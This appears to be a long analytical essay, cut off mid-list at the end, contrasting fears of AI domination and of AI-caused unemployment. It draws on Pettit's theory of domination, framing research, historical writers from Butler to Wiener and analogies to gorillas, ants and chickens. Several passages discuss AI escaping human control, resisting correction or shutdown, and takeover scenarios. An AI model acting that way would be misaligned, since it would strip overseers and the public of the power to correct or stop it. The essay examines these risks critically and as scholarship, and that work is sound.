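# Fear of domination and fear of unemployment in public accounts of advanced AI

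## What are the two fears, and how do they differ?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including systems that developers expect but have not yet built. Some people who warn the public about advanced AI fear domination, in which more capable systems come to decide what happens to humanity, much as humans now decide what happens to other animals. Others fear unemployment, in which machines take over paid work and the people who do that work today lose their income.

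The two fears often appear together. An article in Fast Company Middle East describes AI seizing military systems and starting a nuclear war, as in the *Terminator* films, and in the next sentence turns to AI replacing people in their jobs, which it presents as less sensational but devastating for the individual. Both fears also apply to AI agents, which act on a task themselves, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to act on its answers. An agent works over many steps through software tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, with little supervision. Because it can complete a whole job, it can replace an employee, and it can also do things that nobody has checked.

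The fear of unemployment is a fear of displacement, which is the loss of jobs, wages or bargaining power because machines do the work more cheaply. Displacement includes people who keep their work but earn less from it, such as a translator who has to halve her rate because her clients could otherwise turn to software. It can happen even if the machine has no aims of its own.

### Domination without harm

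The other fear is of domination, a word that people use loosely. Domination is a standing power to decide what happens to others without their consent, whether or not anyone uses that power to harm them. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has worked on the idea for some three decades, traces it in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) to the Roman word *dominatio*, which named the relationship that made a slave dependent on the will of a *dominus*, or master. A free person, by contrast, could choose among a standard range of options regardless of what others wished.

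In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Pettit's main example is a slave with a kind master. The master lets the slave do more or less as he likes, and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still did not count this slave as free, because he needed the master's permission to do as he liked: "It was ultimately the master's will that remained in charge." Pettit finds the same complaint in American politics of the 1760s. When the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the colonies, it also declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists objected to the declaration even though the tax was gone.

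Goldwater (2020) explains the logic behind the example in *Freedom and Actual Interference*. Slavery is a paradigm of unfreedom, so a theory of freedom fails if it cannot explain why a slave is unfree. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the "lucky slave" with a well-meaning owner would be free, which Pettit considers absurd.

Pettit defines dominating someone in a choice as having the power to interfere with that choice at will, or more or less at will. An agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes an earlier version of the definition, from 1996, which adds that the stronger party can interfere "with impunity".

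Domination comes in degrees, and most of it falls far short of slavery. An employer who could fire a worker for speaking against the government dominates her in that one choice, even if he lets her speak. Pettit objects most firmly to power over what he calls the basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and how to run one's own affairs. On his account, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The employer example also shows that power and work are hard to separate as subjects. Pettit told Mounk that American workplaces contain a lot of domination because many employers may fire at will, though it is neither as wide nor as deep as a slave owner's. A clerk who fears replacement by software therefore fears, in part, a power her employer already holds.

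Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's test to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or institution. Rost deliberately chooses a mild case, in which the system tries to fulfil a limited mandate, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve the system and must renew its authority at intervals. Rost argues that even a perfectly benevolent system of this kind would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest what it did.

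People need some understanding of a decision to contest it. Legislators can tell whether a central bank has met its inflation target, and they can replace its leaders. They could do much less about a system whose reasoning no human could follow, and Rost concludes that better institutions would not solve this problem. The conclusion depends on how far the system's abilities exceed human abilities, which Rost assumes for the sake of argument and does not claim to predict.

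A more basic objection comes from Pettit's own conditions. A dominator has to be an agent, individual or collective, and has to be aware of its power, because someone who does not know they have the means to interfere is not, strictly, able to interfere. Hamilton reports the view of Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no wills or intentions and therefore cannot dominate anybody. They think government by algorithm might even reduce domination by taking discretion away from officials. The objection looks strong for software that ranks social media posts, but weaker for an AI agent that keeps track of its own permissions and plans around them. The awareness of power that Pettit requires is arguably less than consciousness and certainly less than malice. Even if the objection holds and "domination" is the wrong word, people could still lose the ability to stop a system that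 has no will.

### Loss of control, disempowerment and extinction

That last possibility is called loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Researchers call the opposite property corrigibility, which Rost describes as a system's cooperation with correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals, even where it has incentives to resist. Loss of control is one route to domination, but it can also happen without AI ruling anyone, as it would if a program copied itself across the internet faster than engineers could delete it.

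Domination can also result from misuse, in which people keep control of AI and turn it against other people. A government could use fully obedient AI systems to watch and punish its citizens. Hamilton's main worry is misuse by technology executives and foreign parties, who can sway elections through algorithms without answering to the voters. Making AI systems more obedient is a sensible response to loss of control, but it doesn't protect people from a ruler the systems already obey.

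Extinction is different from both domination and unemployment. An AI system might contribute to everyone's death, for example by helping to design a pathogen, without ever having power over people. Conversely, people might live long and comfortable lives under AI systems they could not overrule, as members of a kind master's household might. Existential risk is the wider term that covers human extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Comfortable subjection would count as an existential risk only if it were permanent and closed off what humanity might otherwise have become.

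Disempowerment is broader still in one respect. It means that people lose the ability to shape their collective future, which may happen suddenly or gradually, with or without deaths, and with or without a single system in charge. Ordinary harm doesn't require any such loss. For example, a faulty diagnostic tool may injure patients, but the hospital can still withdraw it.

### Two ways of telling the story

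The same AI agent can appear in either warning, so the two fears differ partly in how they are told. Communication scholars call a way of presenting an issue a frame. According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable in a text, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. A text need not contain all four elements. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news about foreign affairs, in which journalists treated civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side.

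What a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. Entman recounts that before the war with Iraq over Kuwait, American news coverage offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions probably followed by war, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. He also describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. When the researchers described a programme as saving 200 of them, 72 percent of subjects chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When they said that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent chose it. Both descriptions were accurate, so showing that a warning has a frame does not show that the warning is false.

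Laid side by side, the frames of domination and unemployment give different answers to almost every question a reader might put to them.

| | Fear of domination | Fear of unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop | Employers who choose machines because they cost less |
| What do people lose? | Their say over what happens to them and to humanity | Jobs, wages and bargaining power |
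| Who gains? | Possibly no person; events serve whatever goals the systems pursue | Owners, sellers of AI, and customers if prices fall |
| How fast? | Suddenly, or by degrees as people hand over decisions | Over years across an economy, overnight for the person dismissed |
| Can people reverse it? | Only with great difficulty, since reversal takes the very power they have lost | Often: firms can rehire and governments can redistribute income, though a lost career may not return |
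| What evidence could exist beforehand? | Mostly indirect: tests of whether present systems accept correction, analogies, arguments about incentives | Mostly direct: payrolls, wages, vacancies, the record of earlier machines |
| Which remedy follows? | Keep the power to correct and shut down; limit what systems may decide; refrain from building some of them | Income support, retraining, protection against dismissal, stronger unions |

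The two fears also differ in the evidence available for them. Job displacement leaves records, even if economists disagree about whether AI or a weak economy caused a given layoff. Domination in Pettit's sense may leave none, because a power can exist for years without anyone using it. A household with a kind master, for example, looks much like one with no master on most days. Good behaviour by an AI system is therefore poor evidence that people could overrule it. They could test this by trying to overrule it, or by testing smaller systems and extrapolating to larger ones, but either method leaves room for honest disagreement. The possible lack of evidence also makes the fear of domination hard to refute, which is both a weakness in the fear and a reason for caution.

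Rost gives a historical example of power being handed back. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to meet a military emergency. He dealt with it within sixteen days and resigned. The office had a six-month limit, and the dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he did not. Rost argues that these safeguards worked because the dictator's advantage over everyone else was bounded. An AI system that far surpassed its overseers might be subject to the same rules on paper, but the overseers would lack the means to enforce them.

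The remedies for the two fears hardly overlap. For the workplace, Pettit recommended to Mounk that the law forbid dismissal without cause, that workers be free to unionise and that the state insure people against losing their jobs. AI systems could still acquire authority that nobody could take back with all these protections in place. Likewise, a flawless off switch would not help a clerk whose employer wants to keep the system running.

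### Each fear as the other side of a hope

Both fears are older than today's technology, and each developed alongside a matching hope. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each with a parallel fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, explain the pairs more plainly and base a British survey on them. The hope of "immortality", a much longer life through better medicine, goes with the fear of "inhumanity", that people will become more machine than human in pursuing it. "Gratification", in which machines meet every desire, goes with "alienation", in which people come to prefer machines to each other.

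The remaining pairs correspond to the two fears at issue. "Ease" is the hope that machines will free people from drudgery, and "obsolescence" is the fear that they will put people out of work. In both cases, a machine does the task. "Dominance" is the hope of using AI to gain power over others, chiefly through better weapons and defences, and "uprising" is the fear that the AI will turn on the people who built it. Because "dominance" here means power that people hope to have over other people, the closest match for Pettit's domination by AI is "uprising". The match is loose, because an uprising suggests open revolt, while an AI could dominate people in Pettit's sense without revolting, even if it treated them kindly.

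Cave and Dihal hold that control mediates between the hope and the fear in every pair. They write, in a passage quoted by Cave and colleagues, that the hopes "contain inherent instabilities", because the conditions for fulfilling each one also make a dystopian future possible. In a lecture at the University of Cambridge, Dihal attributes this to the humanlike qualities that imagined machines need to fulfil people's hopes, because those qualities also give the machines the autonomy to choose otherwise.

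Loss of control explains the fear of uprising well, because a weapon clever enough to outwit every enemy might also outwit its owner. It explains the fear of obsolescence less well, because a machine can make a worker obsolete while doing exactly what it is told. The worker lacks control over the person who gives the machine its orders. If she owned the machine, she would have ease, but her employer owns it, so she becomes obsolete. Control still links each hope to its fear, but in the case of work it is control that some people hold over others, and a more obedient machine would not restore it to her.

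The classification draws on many works, but Cave and colleagues describe it as an account of Western narratives in English. It covers what people imagine about AI, which Cave and Dihal acknowledge may be quite detached from what the technology can do. They argue that these perceptions can still influence how AI is developed and regulated.

### One office, told twice

An invented case shows how much the choice of frame can change a report of the same events. Suppose a wholesale company employs thirty people in accounts. It brings in AI agents to match invoices to deliveries, pay suppliers, chase late payments and draw up the monthly accounts, then dismisses twenty-eight people and keeps two to approve the results. A year later, the agents have standing permission to move money from the company's bank account. The two reviewers approve thousands of payments a day, most of which they have not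 read. The company has saved a lot of money, but it could not run this month's payroll if it switched the agents off.

A reporter who sees displacement first finds out how old the twenty-eight clerks are, what they earned, how many have found other work and at what pay, and where the savings went. For her, the problem is lost livelihoods, caused by a management decision that cheap software made attractive. Her moral judgement is that the owners have kept the gain and left the loss to people who kept the company's books for years. The remedies that follow are notice, severance pay, retraining and perhaps a share of the savings. In this account the agents are equipment. It is worse news for the clerks if they work well, and the reporter has no particular reason to ask what permissions they hold.

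A reporter who sees loss of control starts with the company's bank account. He asks who can trace a payment back to a reason, whether the agents have ever departed from their instructions, and what would happen if someone tried to turn them off. He sees a problem in money being moved for reasons nobody has examined. He blames the company for delegating more than two people can check, and he judges this reckless. He will recommend spending limits, records that a person can read, and a shutdown procedure that the company rehearses. He does not consider wages or severance. He can object to the arrangement without finding a single payment that went astray, just as Pettit can object to a master's power over a slave even if the master is not cruel.

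Both reporters are accurate, but the second has not found domination, at least not on a scale that should alarm the public. The bank can freeze the account, a court can order an inspection, and outside accountants can rebuild the books, though slowly and at some expense. People who fear domination by advanced AI imagine a world in which the bank, the court and the accountants have all made the same arrangement.

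Both reporters would probably mention that the twenty-eight included the last person who knew how to close the books by hand. The first would report that a fifty-six-year-old woman had lost her job. The second would report that the company had relied on her to be able to manage without the agents, and would use her departure to begin arguing that a loss of jobs can lead to a loss of control.

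## Who has raised each fear, and what did they ask for?

Writers raised both fears long before offices had computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863, Samuel Butler argued that people were building their own successors "in the supremacy of the earth". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever. People kept and improved the machines that served them best, and he thought this selection worked faster than natural selection. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which he expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

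Butler expected the machines to be kind. People would live under them much as horses and dogs live under people, and would probably be better off than in their present "wild state". The machines would look after people because they needed people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build new ones. They resemble Pettit's kind master, except that they cannot do without their slaves. Butler thought this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without human help. He considered that a remote prospect, although he noted that machines already helped to make other machines.

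Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he added that anyone who called this impossible had conceded that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". The letter is partly a joke. In a footnote, Butler presents the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ, like those that animals keep from their ancestors. He neither sold machines nor competed with them for work, so he had little to gain beyond amused readers. But he was serious in his last point that if people can no longer get rid of something, they have lost control of it, however well it behaves.

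### From Erewhon to the intelligence explosion

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited Butler's later novel *Erewhon* in 1951 when he considered what would follow if someone built a thinking machine. He first predicted that intellectuals would be afraid of losing their jobs, then raised the larger prospect of machines taking control. People should expect this at some stage, he said, because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He treated this as a reason to ask whether building them was sensible, and proposed no safeguard.

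The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument the form that people still repeat. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) described a machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people could, and that one could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes his conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

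The condition is odd because a docile machine's advice on control would be welcome but not urgent, and there would be no reason to trust the advice of a machine that wasn't docile. Good's paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He worked at a computer laboratory, so he was recommending more of the work he and his colleagues did, though nothing suggests he was insincere.

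Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already described how engineers might get a machine to design its own successor. They would start by building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a little more, one that matched the baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it how they had made it, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

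Good also expected the machines to cause unemployment. They would design cheap robots, which would take orders from people although their "brains" would probably sit in the main machines. The main machines would also cause overpopulation by eliminating disease. Good thought they should make political and economic suggestions to compensate for these problems. He wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two machines would probably decide to join together, which he described as a possible route to world government.

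Good's main worry was therefore that machines would fight each other, and he was relaxed about how much authority people would give a single machine. Rost's treaty monitor has a much narrower mandate than Good's oracle, but Rost still considered it a form of domination. Good treated unemployment as a problem the machines could solve. Directly after Good's essay in the same anthology, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed a simpler remedy. He wrote that being unemployed was a harder job than most and deserved better pay, and that if the pay were high enough, people would happily give up half of it to have a job.

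### From Čapek's robots to the right to an income

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a famous Czech play of 1920, combines both fears. In the play, a company mass-produces artificial people who never tire. Many countries adopt these robots as workers, in Standard Ebooks' summary of the plot. A visitor named Helena Glory thinks they are oppressed, marries the factory manager, and looks for a way to give them souls. Her good intentions end in disaster for humanity. The robots spare one man, Alquist, because he was a worker, but he does not know the formula for making them, and they will wear out without it. According to a synopsis printed with the English edition, they should have spared the company's physicist.

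According to Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Čapek's brother Josef coined the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, which means drudgery or servitude. In the play, a factory grows the robots from a substitute for living matter instead of building them from metal. Čapek connects the two fears by making the same beings first workers and then conquerors. The robots rebel against their own servitude after humans have made themselves dependent on them, but Čapek doesn't claim that unemployment causes the conquest.

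Ten years later, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the other fear "technological unemployment". He defined it as what happens when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for labour. By this definition, a country can keep inventing labour-saving machines without causing technological unemployment, as long as new kinds of work appear just as quickly.

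Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected new work to catch up with the loss of old jobs. He thought farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter as much human effort within his own lifetime. He also predicted that living standards in advancing countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He forecast that humanity could solve its economic problem within a century, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population.

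Keynes's remedy was to share out the remaining work as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He was concerned less with income than with idleness. People had struggled for a living for so long, he argued, that most would be miserable without something to do. He pointed to the wives of rich men, whose money had taken away their traditional tasks and left some close to nervous breakdown. He was writing during a depression, against revolutionaries who saw no way out but violence and conservatives who thought any experiment too risky, and a hopeful long view suited his case against both. But he forecast only average wealth, and did not explain how it would reach a man whose labour nobody wanted to buy.

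Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had just published *Cybernetics*, thought the effects of automation depended on who owned the machines. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he warned the head of the American car workers' union that cheap computers would lead to "the factory without employees". He described a small, fast computer that would take readings from instruments such as thermometers and photoelectric cells and control the machinery. Other sensors would report the results back so that the computer could correct itself. Manufacturers could mass-produce the same apparatus and program it for different industries.

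Wiener thought the new machines differed from earlier ones because they would replace workers' judgement as well as their energy. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers into the armed forces and made it urgent to replace them. He wrote that under the existing ownership of industry, the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He thought those who kept their jobs would suffer too, because workers who compete with slaves, human or mechanical, must accept the conditions of slaves.

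He offered the union two opposite policies and said he would back either. It could help produce the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served workers, or it could try to suppress the ideas altogether. He had already refused to advise a large company on automatic control, but he knew this would achieve little alone because other people would soon have the same ideas. If the union was not interested, he thought he might have to look for a company with a decent labour policy and give it the ideas, but he admitted that he knew of no group both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of them.

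Wiener had a book on the subject coming out the following spring and offered to send Reuther the relevant chapters, but he had refused paid work and asked the union for nothing. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* recounts that his approaches to labour leaders never led to the joint planning he wanted. More than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Over longer periods and across the whole economy, however, automation does not seem to have raised unemployment nearly so much. Wiener correctly predicted that automation would threaten Reuther's members, but the general catastrophe he expected did not happen, at least on his timetable.

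The demand for government action became much more specific in 1964. Twenty-six people signed the memorandum of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. They wrote about nuclear weapons and civil rights, but mostly about "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The committee recorded that it sent the memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March, with copies to congressional leaders and the Secretary of Labor, and soon received a reply from a White House lawyer.

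The committee argued that most Americans needed a job in order to buy things. When a machine replaced a worker, she bought less, so companies made less and other workers lost their jobs in turn. Factories could then sit idle while poor people lacked goods those factories could have made. Creating more jobs would not solve this for long if machines could do the new jobs too. The committee therefore proposed giving every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether or not they worked.

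It supported this with official figures and generous estimates of its own. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent throughout the decade, or about 4 million people. The committee estimated that more than 8 million wanted work, because the official count left out those who had given up looking. Black workers' unemployment rate was regularly more than twice that of white workers, and the committee called promises of jobs to them "a cruel and dangerous hoax". It also noted that a durable machine might already cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced.

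These numbers show that many Americans needed work, but not that computers were the reason. The committee acknowledged that most economists blamed unemployment on too little spending, which the government could correct. It replied that raising demand fast enough had proved impossible in recent years. A few years were weak evidence for the end of the industrial system. Automation has had only a modest long-run effect on total unemployment, which counts against the committee as it does against Wiener. The committee's complaint about distribution does not depend on that forecast, since a country can have plenty of jobs and still leave displaced workers poor.

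The rest of the programme was mostly conventional. The committee wanted 100,000 new teachers trained each year, up to a million units of low-cost housing, public works, rapid transit and higher taxes on excess profits. It asked unions to bargain for people who had already lost their jobs and to organise the unemployed. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, added a note of dissent. They thought these proposals suited an economy of scarcity and that machines would soon do any new conventional work.

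The committee was less consistent about how fast cybernation should proceed. It wanted the government to encourage cybernation, and it rejected slowing technological change to give industry time to adapt. But it also proposed that the government use its licensing power to regulate the "speed and direction" of cybernation to limit hardship. It may have meant only that some industries should wait while others went ahead. Either way, people worried about unemployment were asking for control over the technology itself, which is more often associated with the fear of domination.

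The committee also had some fear of domination. It warned that Americans were "being swept along" by changes they assumed they controlled, and might end up with an efficient, dehumanised society that nobody had chosen. In its account, people lose their say because private companies make the important decisions one purchase at a time, not because any machine seeks power. The committee called for planning by elected bodies.

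Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, had made a more modest request thirteen days before the committee wrote to him, asking Congress for a national commission to study the effects of technology. He acknowledged that technology had brought lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty", but also credited it with giving the country the highest standard of living in the world.

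### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Most people who heard these warnings heard them in the news. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often each fear appeared in the New York Times. They searched the more than 3 million articles that the newspaper published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and found a little over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

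Three paid workers on a crowdsourcing site then read each paragraph. They rated its relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. The concerns included loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. Work appeared twice on the list, as a hope that AI would make it easier or unnecessary and as a concern that AI would take jobs. The researchers then calculated what percentage of each year's AI articles contained each hope or concern.

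By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. Fear for jobs also rose sharply in the last few years, while the hope of easier work became less common. Because the newspaper published far more about AI after 2009, the number of articles that raised either fear grew faster than the shares did. Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years.

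The evidence on loss of control is thin. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in three decades, and they counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they tested this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not belong. Requiring two votes removed all the errors but also lost about 40 percent of the genuine cases. The looser rule was reasonable for such a rare topic, but it makes the exact size of the increase uncertain. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to recognise talk of losing control, ran it on Reddit posts, and found a similar trend between 2010 and 2015.

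Newspapers are an imperfect guide to what their readers fear, partly because they report what prominent people say. A 2009 article that Fast and Horvitz quote describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Another, from 2015, explains why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, had co-chaired the expert panel whose meeting at Asilomar, California, made the front page shortly before coverage of AI began to climb. Some of the increase in fear that he and Fast measured therefore came from experts telling journalists about their fears more often.

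### Warnings from the people who build AI

In the 2020s some of the most prominent warnings came from the heads of AI companies. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers and other public figures in signing a one-sentence statement. They called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not propose how to do so. Two years later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of unemployment, forecasting that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue that governments could redistribute.

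Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang accused Amodei of implying that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed this and had argued for transparency rules that would bind all developers, including Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI took a position between them. He accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but expected the world to grow rich enough to consider policies it could not previously afford. All three had a commercial interest in what the public believed. Huang's customers might buy fewer chips if governments became alarmed, while Amodei and Altman both needed investors to believe that their systems would become extraordinarily capable.

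Huang's complaint is a version of the common charge that companies warn of domination by AI because the warnings are good publicity. A company that calls its product potentially uncontrollable also implies that it is powerful. The company may look more responsible than its competitors, and it may hope for regulations that smaller companies cannot afford to follow.

The charge does not explain where the fear came from, because Butler and Turing described machines taking control long before anyone could found a company to build them. It more plausibly explains why companies repeat the fear. I. J. Good was not running a company either, but he shows how easily a warning about a machine can become an argument for building it soon.

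If the motive is publicity, though, a forecast of unemployment should serve it better than a forecast of domination. Employers have more reason to buy software if they hear that it will soon do half the work of junior office staff than if they hear that it may one day refuse to be switched off. Investors may react differently, since capability alone can attract them, but then the charge of seeking publicity applies to both fears and is not a reason to dismiss only one.

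A warning is better evidence of worry when the person who makes it gives something up. Wiener turned down a contract. The 2023 statement committed its signatories to nothing, so signing it is weak evidence of how worried they were, at least for those who ran AI companies. A company gives stronger evidence when it lets outside evaluators delay one of its products, or pays for an audit that it cannot edit before publication. A pause is harder to interpret, because a company that stops alone gives up sales, but if every company must stop at once, the leader keeps its lead. The tax Amodei proposed would have cost Anthropic money, whereas a company that recommends retraining at public expense risks very little.

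A company may profit from fear of the AI systems it sells, but that doesn't settle whether its warnings are true. People therefore have reason to want evidence about those systems from someone other than the company.

The choice of remedy also affects who benefits from a warning. Evaluators and auditors examine the AI system and might certify that a bookkeeping agent accepts every correction. The wholesale company in the earlier example would then have one more reason to dismiss its clerks. Retraining would help the clerks only if they could find work that machines did not do more cheaply. An income from the state would pay their rent without restoring their bargaining power. A law against dismissal by software alone comes closest to addressing both fears because it keeps a person responsible for the decision, though that person may be the manager who bought the software.

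Companies that warn about AI but continue to build it usually say that if they stopped, less careful competitors would take the lead. Wiener described the same predicament to Reuther in 1949, writing that if he merely stayed aloof, his ideas would pass into less friendly hands. He went to the union first because he trusted no company he knew of, however liberal, to keep its word.

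## Does the comparison with gorillas, chickens and ants hold?

The best-known argument for the fear of domination starts from how humans treat other animals, so it needs no evidence from AI companies. People can decide what happens to gorillas and chickens because people are cleverer, so machines cleverer than people might decide what happens to people. Butler made this comparison in 1863 with horses and dogs, and found it rather comforting. The writers who have revived it since 2014 mostly choose animals that humans have treated worse.

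### Who chose which animal

The gorilla comparison comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes in the preface to his book *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and concludes that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book (2014) contains almost the same sentence but leaves out a step in the argument. In the preface, Bostrom calls the human advantage in general intelligence "modest". He thinks it led people to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and that it compounded as each generation built on the work of the last. His point is about who would decide humanity's fate, and he does not claim that the machine would be hostile.

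Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the comparison its usual name, the "gorilla problem". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. He imagines asking the gorillas how they feel about this, since their species now has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Losing supremacy is different from losing autonomy. Gorillas never had supremacy over anyone, so if they miss anything, it is autonomy. Someone who fears domination in Pettit's sense could accept losing supremacy.

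The comparison changes slightly in retelling. The NZ Herald quoted Russell's verdict on the gorillas accurately but introduced apes as "our genetic progenitors", which humans then superseded. In Russell's version, gorillas are our evolutionary cousins rather than our ancestors, and they still live with the consequences of being superseded.

Russell relies on the comparison less than its fame suggests. He writes that if people had only their unease about superior machines to guide them, the only plausible response would be to ban general-purpose AI. He doubts that a ban would work, because human-level AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars and much of the progress towards it happens on whiteboards, where no one could know in advance which equations to forbid. He therefore turns to the King Midas problem, his name for the difficulty of giving a machine an objective that includes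 everything its makers care about. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved. Russell thinks solving this problem would also solve the gorilla problem, because people would never have to defeat a machine whose aims did not conflict with theirs.

According to RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, ended an interview by suggesting that anyone who wanted to know "what it's like not to be the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". He offered no argument with the remark.

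In August 2025, Hinton tried a more hopeful comparison at a conference in Las Vegas. He said the only model people have of a more intelligent thing "being controlled by a less intelligent thing" is a mother and her baby (Fortune, 2025). He wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so it would care for people instead of trying to overpower them. The baby no longer has control in a later version quoted by TechCentral.ie, where Hinton said AI should be a mother to people and not their assistant, since they could dismiss an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". The article calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent.

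The two versions are hard to combine. A baby controls its mother by crying, which works because she already wants to respond. It cannot choose another mother or overrule her when she is wrong. According to the same article, Hinton also suggested that a superintelligent AI could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering the digital equivalent of sweets. In that example, the adult is in charge. If nobody can dismiss the AI mother, people depend on her goodwill as completely as Pettit's slave depends on his kind master's, even if hers is much more reliable.

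### What happens to each animal

These animals have little in common except that people are more powerful than they are. People harm gorillas mainly because they want what is in the gorillas' habitat. Farmers clear forest, miners dig for minerals, and hunters follow new roads into the forest. Most of these people bear gorillas no ill will. An AI system would harm humans in the same way if it took land, energy or materials that people also needed.

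People give ants even less attention. In a 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session, Stephen Hawking imagined an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric scheme who bears ants no malice but has an anthill in the valley due for flooding. The engineer need not have any use for the anthill to flood it. AI would have to give human survival almost no weight to treat people this way, whereas even a person who destroys gorilla habitat may regret it.

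Chickens suffer for the opposite reason, which is that people want them very much. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion a year. The chicken is among the most numerous birds in history, which is a reason to distrust head counts as a measure of how a species is doing. But chickens live as they do because people need them, so the comparison fits Hinton's own fear rather badly. He told RNZ that it would be bad for people if they were no longer the most intelligent beings, "because we'd no longer be needed". An AI system would have a reason to farm people only if it had some use for their bodies or labour, and nobody has suggested a convincing one.

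A pet's owner cares about it but also decides what it eats, whether it breeds, and when a vet should end its life. Russell gave CNN a similar example, the film *Wall-E*, in which robots feed people and run the spaceships they live on, but people have no reason to learn how to run anything and become "infantilized and enfeebled". Russell thought that losing the incentive to learn would be "another form of catastrophe".

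A speaker who moves from gorillas to ants to chickens in one talk is predicting three different futures. Better welfare rules, for example, would help chickens but not ants. The examples share only the animals' dependence on humans, and the argument can support the claim that people would similarly depend on AI without settling which animal they would resemble.

### The argument in four premises

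Bostrom and Russell each present the comparison in a few sentences. Written out, it needs at least these premises:

1. The fate of less powerful species depends largely on humans.
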